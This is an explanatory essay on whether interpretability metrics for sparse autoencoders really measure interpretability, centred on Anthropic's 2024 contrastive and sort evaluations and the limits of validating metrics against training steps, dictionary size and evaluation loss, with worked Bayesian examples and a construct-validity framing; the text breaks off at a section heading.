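# Do interpretability metrics that pass sanity checks on training steps and feature counts track interpretability?

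## Sparse autoencoders and how their features are scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A popular tool for studying activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this and to compare SAEs, they have several measures of how interpretable the directions are. The question here is whether to trust these measures, and in particular how much more to trust one that rises when researchers train the SAE for longer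 or make it larger.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, one number in the list, is a poor unit of study because it can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties or concepts) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time.

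Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, as a toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model receives four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token, and has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly for A and assigns equal probability to three tokens otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two inputs. Partly for this reason, the team stopped trying to build models with readable neurons and turned to extracting better units from ordinary models.

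### What a sparse autoencoder does

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished model and leave the model itself unchanged. Write x for the activations of one token. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns x into a longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

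z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z corresponds to one latent, a unit with a direction (its column of D) and a rule for when it is active (its row of E, with an offset). Much of the literature calls latents "features", but it is safer to keep the terms separate because it is uncertain whether a latent captures a feature of the model.

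Training minimises a loss that combines squared error with a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ is a weight the researcher chooses. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of only three numbers, x = (3.1, 5.5, 1.8), and an SAE with six latents and b = 0. The encoder outputs 5 for latent 2, 2.5 for latent 4, and zero for the other four. Latent 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent 4 has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the decoder computes

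5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 5.5, 2)

The squared error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.05. With λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.01 × 7.5 = 0.075, and the loss is 0.125. The middle neuron's value of 5.5 is the sum of 4 from latent 2 and 1.5 from latent 4, so someone who looked at that neuron alone would see a mixture of the two.

In one of many variants, Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. This fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking all activations towards zero.

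There is decent evidence that the method yields units that are easier to interpret than neurons. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one author blindly rated samples drawn from the full range of activation strengths, on a rubric where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median sample from a latent scored 12.

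### What the training numbers measure

Four quantities come up whenever researchers describe an SAE:

- Dictionary size is the number of latents, also called width.
- L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In the example above it is 2.
- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. If the average squared error is 0.05 and the activations lie at an average squared distance of 5 from their mean, explained variance is 1 − 0.05/5 = 0.99.
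- Evaluation loss is the training loss (squared error plus sparsity penalty) measured on data that the SAE did not see in training.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

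All of these are easy to compute, but none of them measures interpretability. Dictionary size includes latents that may be useless. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million SAE were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. L0 counts the active latents but does not measure what they respond to, and pressure towards a low L0 can even damage latents. In *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason. It misses them because more specific latents have taken over those cases, and activating one latent instead of two keeps L0 lower. The original neurons would score perfectly on explained variance, because they "reconstruct" themselves exactly, even though nobody could interpret them.

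Requiring both good reconstruction and low L0 does not help either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation. Such an SAE would be a list of the data with no structure in it. Even in less extreme cases, extra latents make a low error easier to reach, so squared error is a poor basis for comparing SAEs of different sizes.

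Evaluation loss has these problems too, and it also depends on λ. Templeton and colleagues found that, at the λ they used, SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they called the loss "only a proxy" and said they had no gold-standard measure of quality. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information in the SAE and the data together, did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed.

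Another common metric, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 0% means it predicts as badly as it would with the activations deleted, and 100% means it predicts as well as it does with them intact. This metric reflects the model's behavior more directly, but deleting the activations harms prediction so much that scores can be high even when the reconstruction makes predictions much worse. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%, but with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

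### The auto-interpretability score

A more direct approach is to ask whether anyone can describe what a latent responds to. People are too slow to do this for millions of latents, so researchers use language models. The method began with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly. Researchers have since applied the method to SAEs, for example in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

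The pipeline first runs ten million tokens of text through the language model and its SAE and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it then selects 40 short passages in which the latent fires, marks the active tokens, and gives the passages to a language model, called the explainer, which is asked to describe what they have in common. For example, one latent fires in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer's description begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentions returns and reversals.

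A separate call to a language model, the scorer, receives this explanation together with passages that were not in the explainer's input. Some of these passages activate the latent and others do not, and the scorer predicts which do. Here, it should select a passage on the term "regression" and reject one that names a baritone. The score measures how well its predictions match the recorded activity.

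Versions of the procedure differ mainly in what the scorer predicts. In simulation scoring, it estimates how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values. In detection scoring, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones where the latent fires. Lower cost is one reason for the newer methods, detection and fuzzing. With an open model as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost per 100,000 latents at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

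Detection gives a full score to an explanation that identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it, while fuzzing can give a high score to one that names the right word but ignores the context. An explanation can also score well despite being far too broad. Gao and colleagues cite an example from the OpenAI work, a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored high, although it is wrong about every other use of the word. Random test passages rarely contain the word, so these errors rarely lower the score. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

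An explanation's score also depends on the test passages. Explanations written from a latent's strongest activations tend to be crisp but to fail on its weaker ones, and researchers will miss this if they also test on the strongest. The mix of active and inactive passages affects how a score should be interpreted. SAEBench tests each latent on ten random passages and four in which the latent is active. If the latent is inactive in all ten random passages, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time (ten out of fourteen) without using the explanation.

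*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of such choices. It varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanations, and compared the effect with that of switching to another type of SAE. The pipeline choices mattered more on every metric tested. For simulation scores on a small model, Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages over many latents varied less (mean detection scores on that model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora), but the ten highest-scoring latents under one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring under another. The study tests reliability, meaning whether the scores are consistent, and consistent scores could still measure the wrong thing.

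### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" in at least three senses, so it isn't obvious what an interpretability metric should measure. A latent may be describable, meaning that a person can say what it responds to. It may be faithful, meaning that it matches something the model really computes. Or it may be useful for a task, such as removing a piece of knowledge from the model. An auto-interpretability score is direct evidence only of describability, but people often read it as evidence of faithfulness and usefulness too.

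A description can correctly say when a neuron fires without being faithful to what it computes. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The description "fires on full stops" fits both, though the computations have little in common. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's explanations by both observing and intervening on the neurons. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little causal effect.

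An SAE learns from activations alone, so its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested this for a few hand-picked latents. One is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. When they set this latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence of faithfulness, since the SAE had no access to the model's outputs during training, but such a test takes far more work than an automatic score.

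A latent can also score poorly even though its effect on the model is clear. Paulo and colleagues found one that causes the model to produce words related to reputation, but whose activity has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. Its detection score was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing on a balanced test. A researcher who ranked latents by that score would discard it.

Usefulness is a separate criterion, and Karvonen and colleagues included several practical tests of it in SAEBench. Two of these, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), delete a few latents and measure how the accuracy of classifiers changes. Simpler baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the suite's tasks. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction at a given L0 but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. An SAE can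 evidently be good in one sense and mediocre in another, so it matters which sense a metric is supposed to track.

No one has a list of the features that a language model really contains, so researchers cannot match latents against one and keep the metric that agrees best with the matches. Toy models with known features, which Bricken and colleagues relied on in their early work, are a partial substitute, and so are collections of labelled concepts. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 classification datasets for this purpose, but conceded that the approach rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

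The remaining option is to check the metric indirectly. A researcher picks a quantity that should change with the quality of the latents, such as the number of training steps, the dictionary size or the evaluation loss, and sees whether the metric changes with it. But these easily measured quantities themselves fail as measures of interpretability. Even so, Anthropic's interpretability team used such checks in 2024 to decide which of its evaluations to take seriously.

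## Anthropic's 2024 evaluations and the checks they had to pass

By the summer of 2024, several research groups had proposed new SAE designs that beat the standard one on reconstruction at a given L0. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to know whether the latents had improved too, but had no systematic way to find out. In August, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) described two new evaluations in *Circuits Updates*, and a case study in the same update used them to compare six designs.

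The team worried that the new designs might achieve a better L0 only because their training penalizes it more directly. The standard penalty grows in proportion to a latent's activation, whereas one alternative, the tanh penalty, levels off. In the version that Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues later published in *Circuits Updates* (2025), a latent with activation a and a direction of length 1 adds tanh(4a) to the penalty, before the overall weight is applied. Raising a from 0.5 to 5 multiplies the standard penalty by ten but increases the tanh penalty by less than 4%. The sum of these tanh terms is close to a count of the active latents, which is what L0 measures, so a good L0 is unsurprising and is little evidence of what the latents respond to.

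In an earlier, inconclusive test reported in its June 2024 update, Anthropic compared standard SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations, and Gated SAEs, which decide whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. Team members rated 100 latents for consistency and complexity, each on a five-point scale, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They found no discernible difference between the SAE types, and acknowledged that their evaluations "don't get to the heart of what we care about".

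### The two evaluations

In both August evaluations, Claude predicts which text activates a latent. Claude works directly from examples of the latent's activity rather than from a written explanation, as in the auto-interpretability pipeline, which rules out errors by an explainer. But a high score shows only that the examples share a pattern Claude can recognise, not that anyone has described the pattern correctly.

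The contrastive eval measures how common a problem is that the team kept encountering in practice. A latent that seems to represent flowers may be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either the latent doesn't capture a clean concept, or the researchers have misread it. The team listed about a hundred concepts, from photosynthesis and the taste of coffee to imbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that omits it but is otherwise as similar as possible. The eval uses latents that are active on only one sentence of a pair. Claude receives the latent's top examples, with activation values, and picks which of the two sentences activates it, so guessing would be right half the time.

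There are two ways to turn the answers into a score. The unweighted score is the percentage of correct answers. The weighted score gives more importance to cases in which the latent is strongly active:

weighted score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the latent's activation on the sentence that triggers it, divided by its maximum over the SAE's training data. In an invented example, suppose a latent has three test pairs with weights 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and Claude gets only the first right. The unweighted score is 1/3, or 33%, and the weighted score is 0.8/1.0, or 80%.

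The sort eval tests whether a latent's examples belong together. Claude receives the strongest examples for each of two latents and decides which latent a further example is more likely to activate. Guessing is again right half the time. If a latent responds to several unrelated things, its top examples don't help much in predicting the next one, and accuracy drops. SAEs also contain clusters of latents that seem to represent almost the same concept but fire in different contexts, and the team wanted to know whether their meanings could be told apart.

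### Choosing metrics by their link to the loss

Lindsey and colleagues first revised the method, especially the prompts, and then confirmed that both evals passed a set of sanity checks. *Enterprise AI Analysis of Anthropic's "Circuits Updates August 2024"*, a second-hand account by OwnYourAI.com, a company that sells AI services, describes four checks. People also struggled where Claude did, Claude's reasoning looked sound on inspection, scores rose with longer SAE training and more latents, and scores correlated with the loss. If the account is accurate, the first two checks are valuable because they concern individual answers, so they could expose a judge that was guessing or was right for bad reasons. The other two concern only which way average scores move.

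By the time of the case study, the team had many candidate metrics and needed to decide which to rely on. They used SAEs trained on a medium-sized language model. The standard SAE had about 260,000 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They varied the dictionary size or the number of training tokens, plotted each metric against evaluation loss, and looked for metrics that reliably improved as the loss fell. They used Claude 3 Haiku for all the judging.

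The team justified the checks by a "strong prior", based on earlier experiments, that "improvements in evaluation loss correspond to improvements in feature quality". Later experiments have cast some doubt on this belief. Three metrics passed: the sort eval on randomly selected pairs of latents, and the weighted and unweighted contrastive evals. The team described their patterns as "roughly consistent", and the update gives no threshold for passing.

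Results for the SAE trained on only 32 million tokens, 8% of the full run, were often out of line with the rest, and the team thought this SAE was probably unusual in many ways. That is plausible, because they varied training length by taking snapshots from a single full-length run instead of training separate, shorter ones. The early snapshots had not gone through the cooldown at the end, when the learning rate falls, so they differ from finished short runs in more than token count. Unfortunately, the team could interpret this SAE's results least, even though a metric of latent quality should show its clearest drop on the least trained SAE.

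The team needed metrics other than the loss because losses are not comparable between designs. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty in its loss, and a tanh penalty is on a different scale from the standard one. The team could use the loss to rank standard SAEs against each other, but not to rank a standard SAE against a TopK one. The three metrics were supposed to make comparisons between designs possible.

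### The comparison of six designs

To compare the designs, the team fixed the dictionary size and the number of training tokens and varied the sparsity pressure. This produced a curve of score against squared error for each design. They added the main change from each outside group's paper to the team's own settings, without trying to reproduce the group's setup exactly.

The new designs did better than the standard SAE and about equally well as each other. Lindsey and colleagues advised against reading much into the small differences between them because their evaluations were probably too imprecise to measure these. They suggested that ease of use or robustness at larger scales might be better reasons to choose one design over another. In their review of earlier benchmarks, Karvonen and colleagues cite the result as showing that most variants perform comparably and outperform the standard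 ReLU SAE, but they do not mention how Anthropic picked the metrics.

Anthropic's earlier experience with the tanh penalty bears on the "strong prior". The team had tried the penalty and dropped it because it improved both standard metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but produced latents that were harder to interpret, many of them active on a large share of tokens. In August, the tanh SAE had no more of these frequently active latents than the other new designs did, and they were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that other changes to its training procedure explained the improvement, but it had not run experiments to test this.

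### Problems with the validation

The team selected the three metrics because they track the loss, so the fact that they do is only weak evidence in their favour. If 40 worthless metrics each had a 5% chance of passing a test, about two would pass. A bigger concern than chance is probably that the procedure favours any metric that moves with the loss, for whatever reason. Chance is less of a worry because the surviving evals are sensibly designed and agree with one another, although some of that agreement was guaranteed because two of the three score the same answers in different ways.

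The same procedure can also lead a team to discard good metrics. The sort eval was partly meant to test whether closely related latents can be told apart, but the version that passed the checks uses random pairs, and two latents drawn at random from 260,000 will seldom be closely related. A version that paired similar latents might well score lower as dictionaries grow, because larger dictionaries tend to divide one concept among several latents. The lower score would reflect a real drawback of larger dictionaries, but a team that kept only metrics that improve as the loss falls would discard this version.

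The team checked its metrics by varying dictionary size and training tokens on standard SAEs. It then used them to compare SAEs that differed in design and sparsity pressure, with dictionary size and training tokens fixed. The check didn't cover those differences, and the metrics could mislead here because some of the new designs remove weak activations. Suppose a new design leaves the direction of the invented latent from above unchanged but sets every activation below 0.2 of the maximum to zero. The two pairs that Claude got wrong drop out of the test, because the latent is now inactive on both sentences. The unweighted score rises from 33% to 100% and the weighted score from 80% to 100%. The latent has become easier to read if the weak activations were noise, but the scores rise just as much if those activations carried information that the SAE has now lost. Anthropic had raised a similar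 doubt about its automatic scores in June, noting that having fewer weak activations might make the task easier.

Sparsity could also make the new designs look more interpretable than they are. At the same squared error, they have a lower L0 than the standard design. If latents in sparser SAEs are easier to judge regardless of design, the new designs will score higher at the same squared error even when their latents are no better at equal L0. The June ratings showed no difference between designs, which fits this explanation, although 100 latents may be too few to reveal a small gap. The new designs would still be worth having for their better reconstruction, even if their latents were no more interpretable.

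In the last and most questionable step, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the new designs are better than the standard one, "validating our method of analysis". But the team had turned to the metrics because it did not know whether the new designs were better. The result cannot fully support both the designs and the metrics, because each conclusion assumes the other. It may not support the metrics at all. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a metric is equally likely to track interpretability or merely to give higher scores when weak activations are absent. If it tracks interpretability, say the new designs have a 70% chance of scoring higher, because they might not really be better. If it merely gives higher scores when weak activations are absent, they are certain to score higher. When they do score higher, the probability that the metric tracks interpretability falls from 50% to 0.35/0.85,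 or about 41%.

Someone already confident in the new designs would put the 70% closer to 100%, and the result would then barely change their confidence in the metric. To support the metric, the team would have needed a result that a metric that merely rewards sparse activity would not also produce.

The update's claims are modest. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat its contents like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The team calls interpretability a "nebulous concept", says the two evals measure only one notion of it, and expects that a full picture will require a diverse set of evaluations. The team needed to know whether switching designs would make the latents much worse, as the tanh penalty once had, and a crude metric can be good enough to catch a failure of that size. Ranking designs that are close in quality is much harder, and the team declined to trust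 its scores for that purpose.

### Later work at Anthropic

Anthropic later adopted a tanh penalty. Conerly and colleagues describe a training setup that combines it with JumpReLU, a function that sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. They give the full loss and recommended settings but report no interpretability scores. They also say they "haven't extensively ablated" their choices, meaning they had not tested most of them one at a time.

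*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two evals to transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of one of the model's MLP layers (the blocks that contain its neurons) from that layer's input, instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. In the cross-layer version, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. The team trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents on a small model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scores on both evals rose with scale, but the larger transcoders also trained for more steps, so the results do not separate the effect of size from that of training.

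Other findings in the paper indicate that scores on the two evals can improve while the latents become narrower and the transcoder-based replacement for the model becomes somewhat less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and latents seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. They also changed activations inside the model and checked whether the replacement reacted in the same way. The direction of the effects was largely consistent across sizes, with signs of a slight decline in larger dictionaries, and errors in their magnitude were clearly worse in larger ones. The paper describes interpretability as "ultimately a qualitative property".

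Anthropic has also tried evaluations that depend less on a language model's judgement. In one study, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with latents related to social biases and political ideologies, adding a constant in each latent's direction to the model's internal state and examining the outputs. An October 2024 post in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* compared classifiers built on latents with those built on raw activations. Both approaches test whether latents are useful for something, which the sort and contrastive evals do not.

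The sort eval is still in use, and recent work shows that its results depend on which examples the judge sees. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran it on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They compared transcoder latents with the model's own neurons, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Claude saw ten excerpts for each unit, and each setting had 500 trials, so a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts were the ten with the strongest activations, as in Anthropic's original version. They fell noticeably behind when the researchers ranked a unit's stored excerpts by peak activation, split the list into ten equal-sized groups and drew one excerpt from each.

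Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In transcoders with a million latents, only about 22,000 latents had a close match in the second run. A sort eval cannot detect this because it uses examples from one trained dictionary at a time, and a latent can have consistent examples even if no other run would produce it.

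## Why passing a check does not show what a metric measures

Anthropic's checks on the contrastive and sort evals rest on an argument that other researchers also use. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The interpretability of an SAE's latents improves with a reference variable, such as more training steps, a larger dictionary or a lower evaluation loss.
2. A metric that tracks interpretability should therefore improve with the same variable.
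3. This metric does improve with it.
4. So this metric tracks interpretability.

The last step does not follow, even if the other three are true. For example, scores on a reading test should rise with age, because older children read better than younger ones. But shoe size also rises with age, and it does not measure reading.

Many things besides interpretability change as an SAE trains or grows. Reconstruction improves. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to respond to more specific things, which may make their examples easier for a language model to recognise, whether or not the latents match anything computed by the model the SAE was trained on. If fewer latents stay dead, any average that counts a dead latent as zero rises. A metric could pass the checks by responding to only one of these changes. The check against evaluation loss is especially easy to pass because the loss includes reconstruction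 error, so any metric that rewards good reconstruction is likely to improve as the loss falls.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, raises the same objection to two other checks, which test whether a metric gives the same score when rerun and whether it distinguishes between SAEs. Any arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass both. For instance, the sum of all the encoder's weights is identical on every run and differs between SAEs, but it has no obvious connection to interpretability.

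### How much a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence from passing a check can be. Suppose a researcher gives a new metric a 40% chance of tracking interpretability, a 40% chance of tracking a correlate such as reconstruction, and a 20% chance of being noise. Suppose also that a metric that tracks interpretability would pass a training check 95% of the time, one that tracks a correlate 80% of the time, and one that is noise 5% of the time. To update on a pass, the researcher multiplies each starting probability by the matching pass rate and divides by the overall chance of a pass, 71%.

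| The metric tracks | Before the check | Chance of passing | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| A correlate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Nothing (noise) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The pass nearly rules out that the metric measures noise, but the odds that it measures interpretability rather than a correlate rose only from 1:1 to about 1.19:1. Passing a similar check, such as one against dictionary size, would multiply those odds by about 1.19 again if the two checks were independent. They probably aren't, because many of the same correlates change with both dictionary size and training.

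A check provides much stronger evidence if a metric that tracks only a correlate of interpretability would probably fail it. In a null-model test, for example, the researcher runs the metric on an untrained or randomised system and requires a clearly lower score than on the trained system. If a metric that tracks interpretability passes with probability 0.8 and one that tracks a correlate passes with probability 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds by four, to about 4.75 to 1. About eight independent checks of the earlier kind would have the same effect.

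The 0.2 depends on choosing the right null model. An SAE with random weights reconstructs badly, so a metric that only tracked reconstruction would give it a low score and pass the test. The null model has to reconstruct about as well as the real system, but lack whatever makes latents interpretable, to expose such a metric. Several popular metrics have failed null-model tests.

### Using a metric where nobody has checked it

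A metric that tracks interpretability in the SAEs used for the check can still mislead researchers who apply it to something else. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made a similar point about tests of personality and ability in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". They discuss a questionnaire that compares students' interests with those of people in various occupations. Students with high engineering scores were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. This is weak evidence that the art or management scores also predict students' careers, because interests in those fields may settle later in life.

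Likewise, Anthropic's checks supported the claim that the metric rises as a standard SAE trains, but the comparison of six designs depended on a different claim, that the metric correctly ranks a TopK SAE against a standard one.

A second gap is that a metric can be good enough to tell a bad SAE from a good one but useless for picking the better of two good ones. A training check often compares a barely trained SAE with a finished one, while researchers usually want to choose between two finished SAEs that differ in a single setting. Chanin measured how well SAE metrics agree in both situations. On four deliberately different SAEs, the metrics' rankings had a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four variants of one design, the correlation was 0.08. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between these variants that clearly stood out from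 the random variation between training runs and snapshots, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

Lindsey and colleagues revised their prompts before confirming that the evals passed, which is a sensible way to build a metric but makes the pass less informative. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a worthless metric, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In the example above, raising the probability of a pass under the noise hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.64 would mean that a pass no longer ruled out even noise. Versions of a prompt are seldom independent, so 64% is too high for most real cases, but trying several versions still makes a chance pass more likely.

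*CE-Bench* (2025), an interpretability benchmark for SAEs, was tuned more explicitly. Its score adds two component scores and applies a sparsity penalty, and its developers searched for the penalty weight that made the score agree best with existing methods. This is reasonable if the aim is a substitute that takes less compute, but it partly builds in agreement with those methods, and the new score may share their faults. Cronbach and Meehl held that a test with a new scoring procedure is a new test and needs fresh data. For an SAE metric, that would mean fixing the prompts and weights first, then running the check on SAEs that were not used in the tuning.

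### How much a failure is worth

The checks are still worth running, because they take little effort and a failure can be much more informative than a pass. In the invented example, a metric that fails the training check has only a 7% chance of tracking interpretability, down from 40%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes that nobody should rely on a metric that fails its sanity checks, though passing them doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. *Position* (2025), a paper on metrics for generative models, defends even very artificial checks because a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. It also concedes that a metric can be useful without passing every check.

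The 7% figure assumes that interpretability improves with the reference variable. If this assumption is doubtful, the check can favour the wrong metric. Suppose the researcher is only 70% sure of the assumption, and that a valid metric would pass 5% of the time if the assumption were false. The chance that a valid metric passes falls to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, which is lower than the correlate's 0.8. A failure now reduces the probability that the metric tracks interpretability only from 40% to 32%. After a pass, the metric is more likely to track the correlate than interpretability.

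There is reason to doubt some of the usual reference variables. Karvonen and colleagues warn that maximising reconstruction might reduce interpretability. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched SAE latents from image models to attributes that people had labelled, then changed one attribute of an image, such as a bird's belly pattern from solid to striped, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries produced better matches, but their latents tended to respond less well to the changes. The response score would therefore fail a check that required improvement with size, although it arguably tests the latents more directly than the matching score does. Part of the improvement in matching is also an artefact, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates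 for each attribute. The team corrects for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE.

When a metric and a reference variable disagree, Cronbach and Meehl say the fault may lie in the test, the theory that produced the prediction, or the experiment. Anthropic's team in effect blamed the experiment when its least trained SAE did not fit the pattern of the others. Chanin blames the metric if its score declines systematically through training. This seems right for training steps, at least over a long stretch, because it is hard to believe that an SAE whose latents are still nearly random is more interpretable than a fully trained one. It is much less clear for dictionary size and loss, and a metric that fails those checks is worth examining more closely before anyone discards it.

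A researcher who is fond of a metric could abuse this freedom by always blaming the theory. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the researcher goes on to use a better theory. They also require anyone who modifies the theory to test the new version on fresh data.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no fully trustworthy measure to check a test against. They called such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores reflect the construct, and researchers investigate this by checking whether the scores follow the pattern that a theory of the construct predicts. The theory is a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things that people can observe.

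They give a fictional example. Scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since failure would upset ambitious students too. X also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fellow students and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The average scores of four diagnosed groups, from patients with anxiety to psychopathic personalities, are in the expected order. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. This last result provides much of the support for the anxiety interpretation because it counts against ambition, while the correlation with sweating was compatible with both explanations.

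Knowing only that a metric rises with training is like knowing only the sweating result for test X. Adding dictionary size and loss would be a bit like measuring sweating again after a second exam. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to predictions about very different kinds of evidence, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit all of them. For interpretability, this evidence could include how the metric compares with human ratings, what happens when a latent is deleted, and how the metric scores a null model.

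On this view, a very strong correlation with the reference variable is also a warning sign. Test developers select items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age would be suspect because it would measure little except age. Similarly, a metric that followed evaluation loss almost perfectly would give almost no information beyond the loss itself. Selecting metrics by how closely they follow loss, without an upper limit, could therefore select the least useful ones.

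The framework still allows a metric to start from an imperfect reference variable. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable, and they put some trust in the expansion of mercury because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent. For instance, it gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physics eventually explained why. People could then treat a disagreement between touch and the thermometer as evidence against touch. An interpretability metric could start from training steps in the same way, but its developers would still have to find a regularity comparable to the stable melting points.

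They would also have to say what they mean by interpretability. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. Similarly, a latent with a simple description and no effect on the model's output is a success for researchers who want describable latents and a failure for those who want faithful ones.

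### Convergent and discriminant validity

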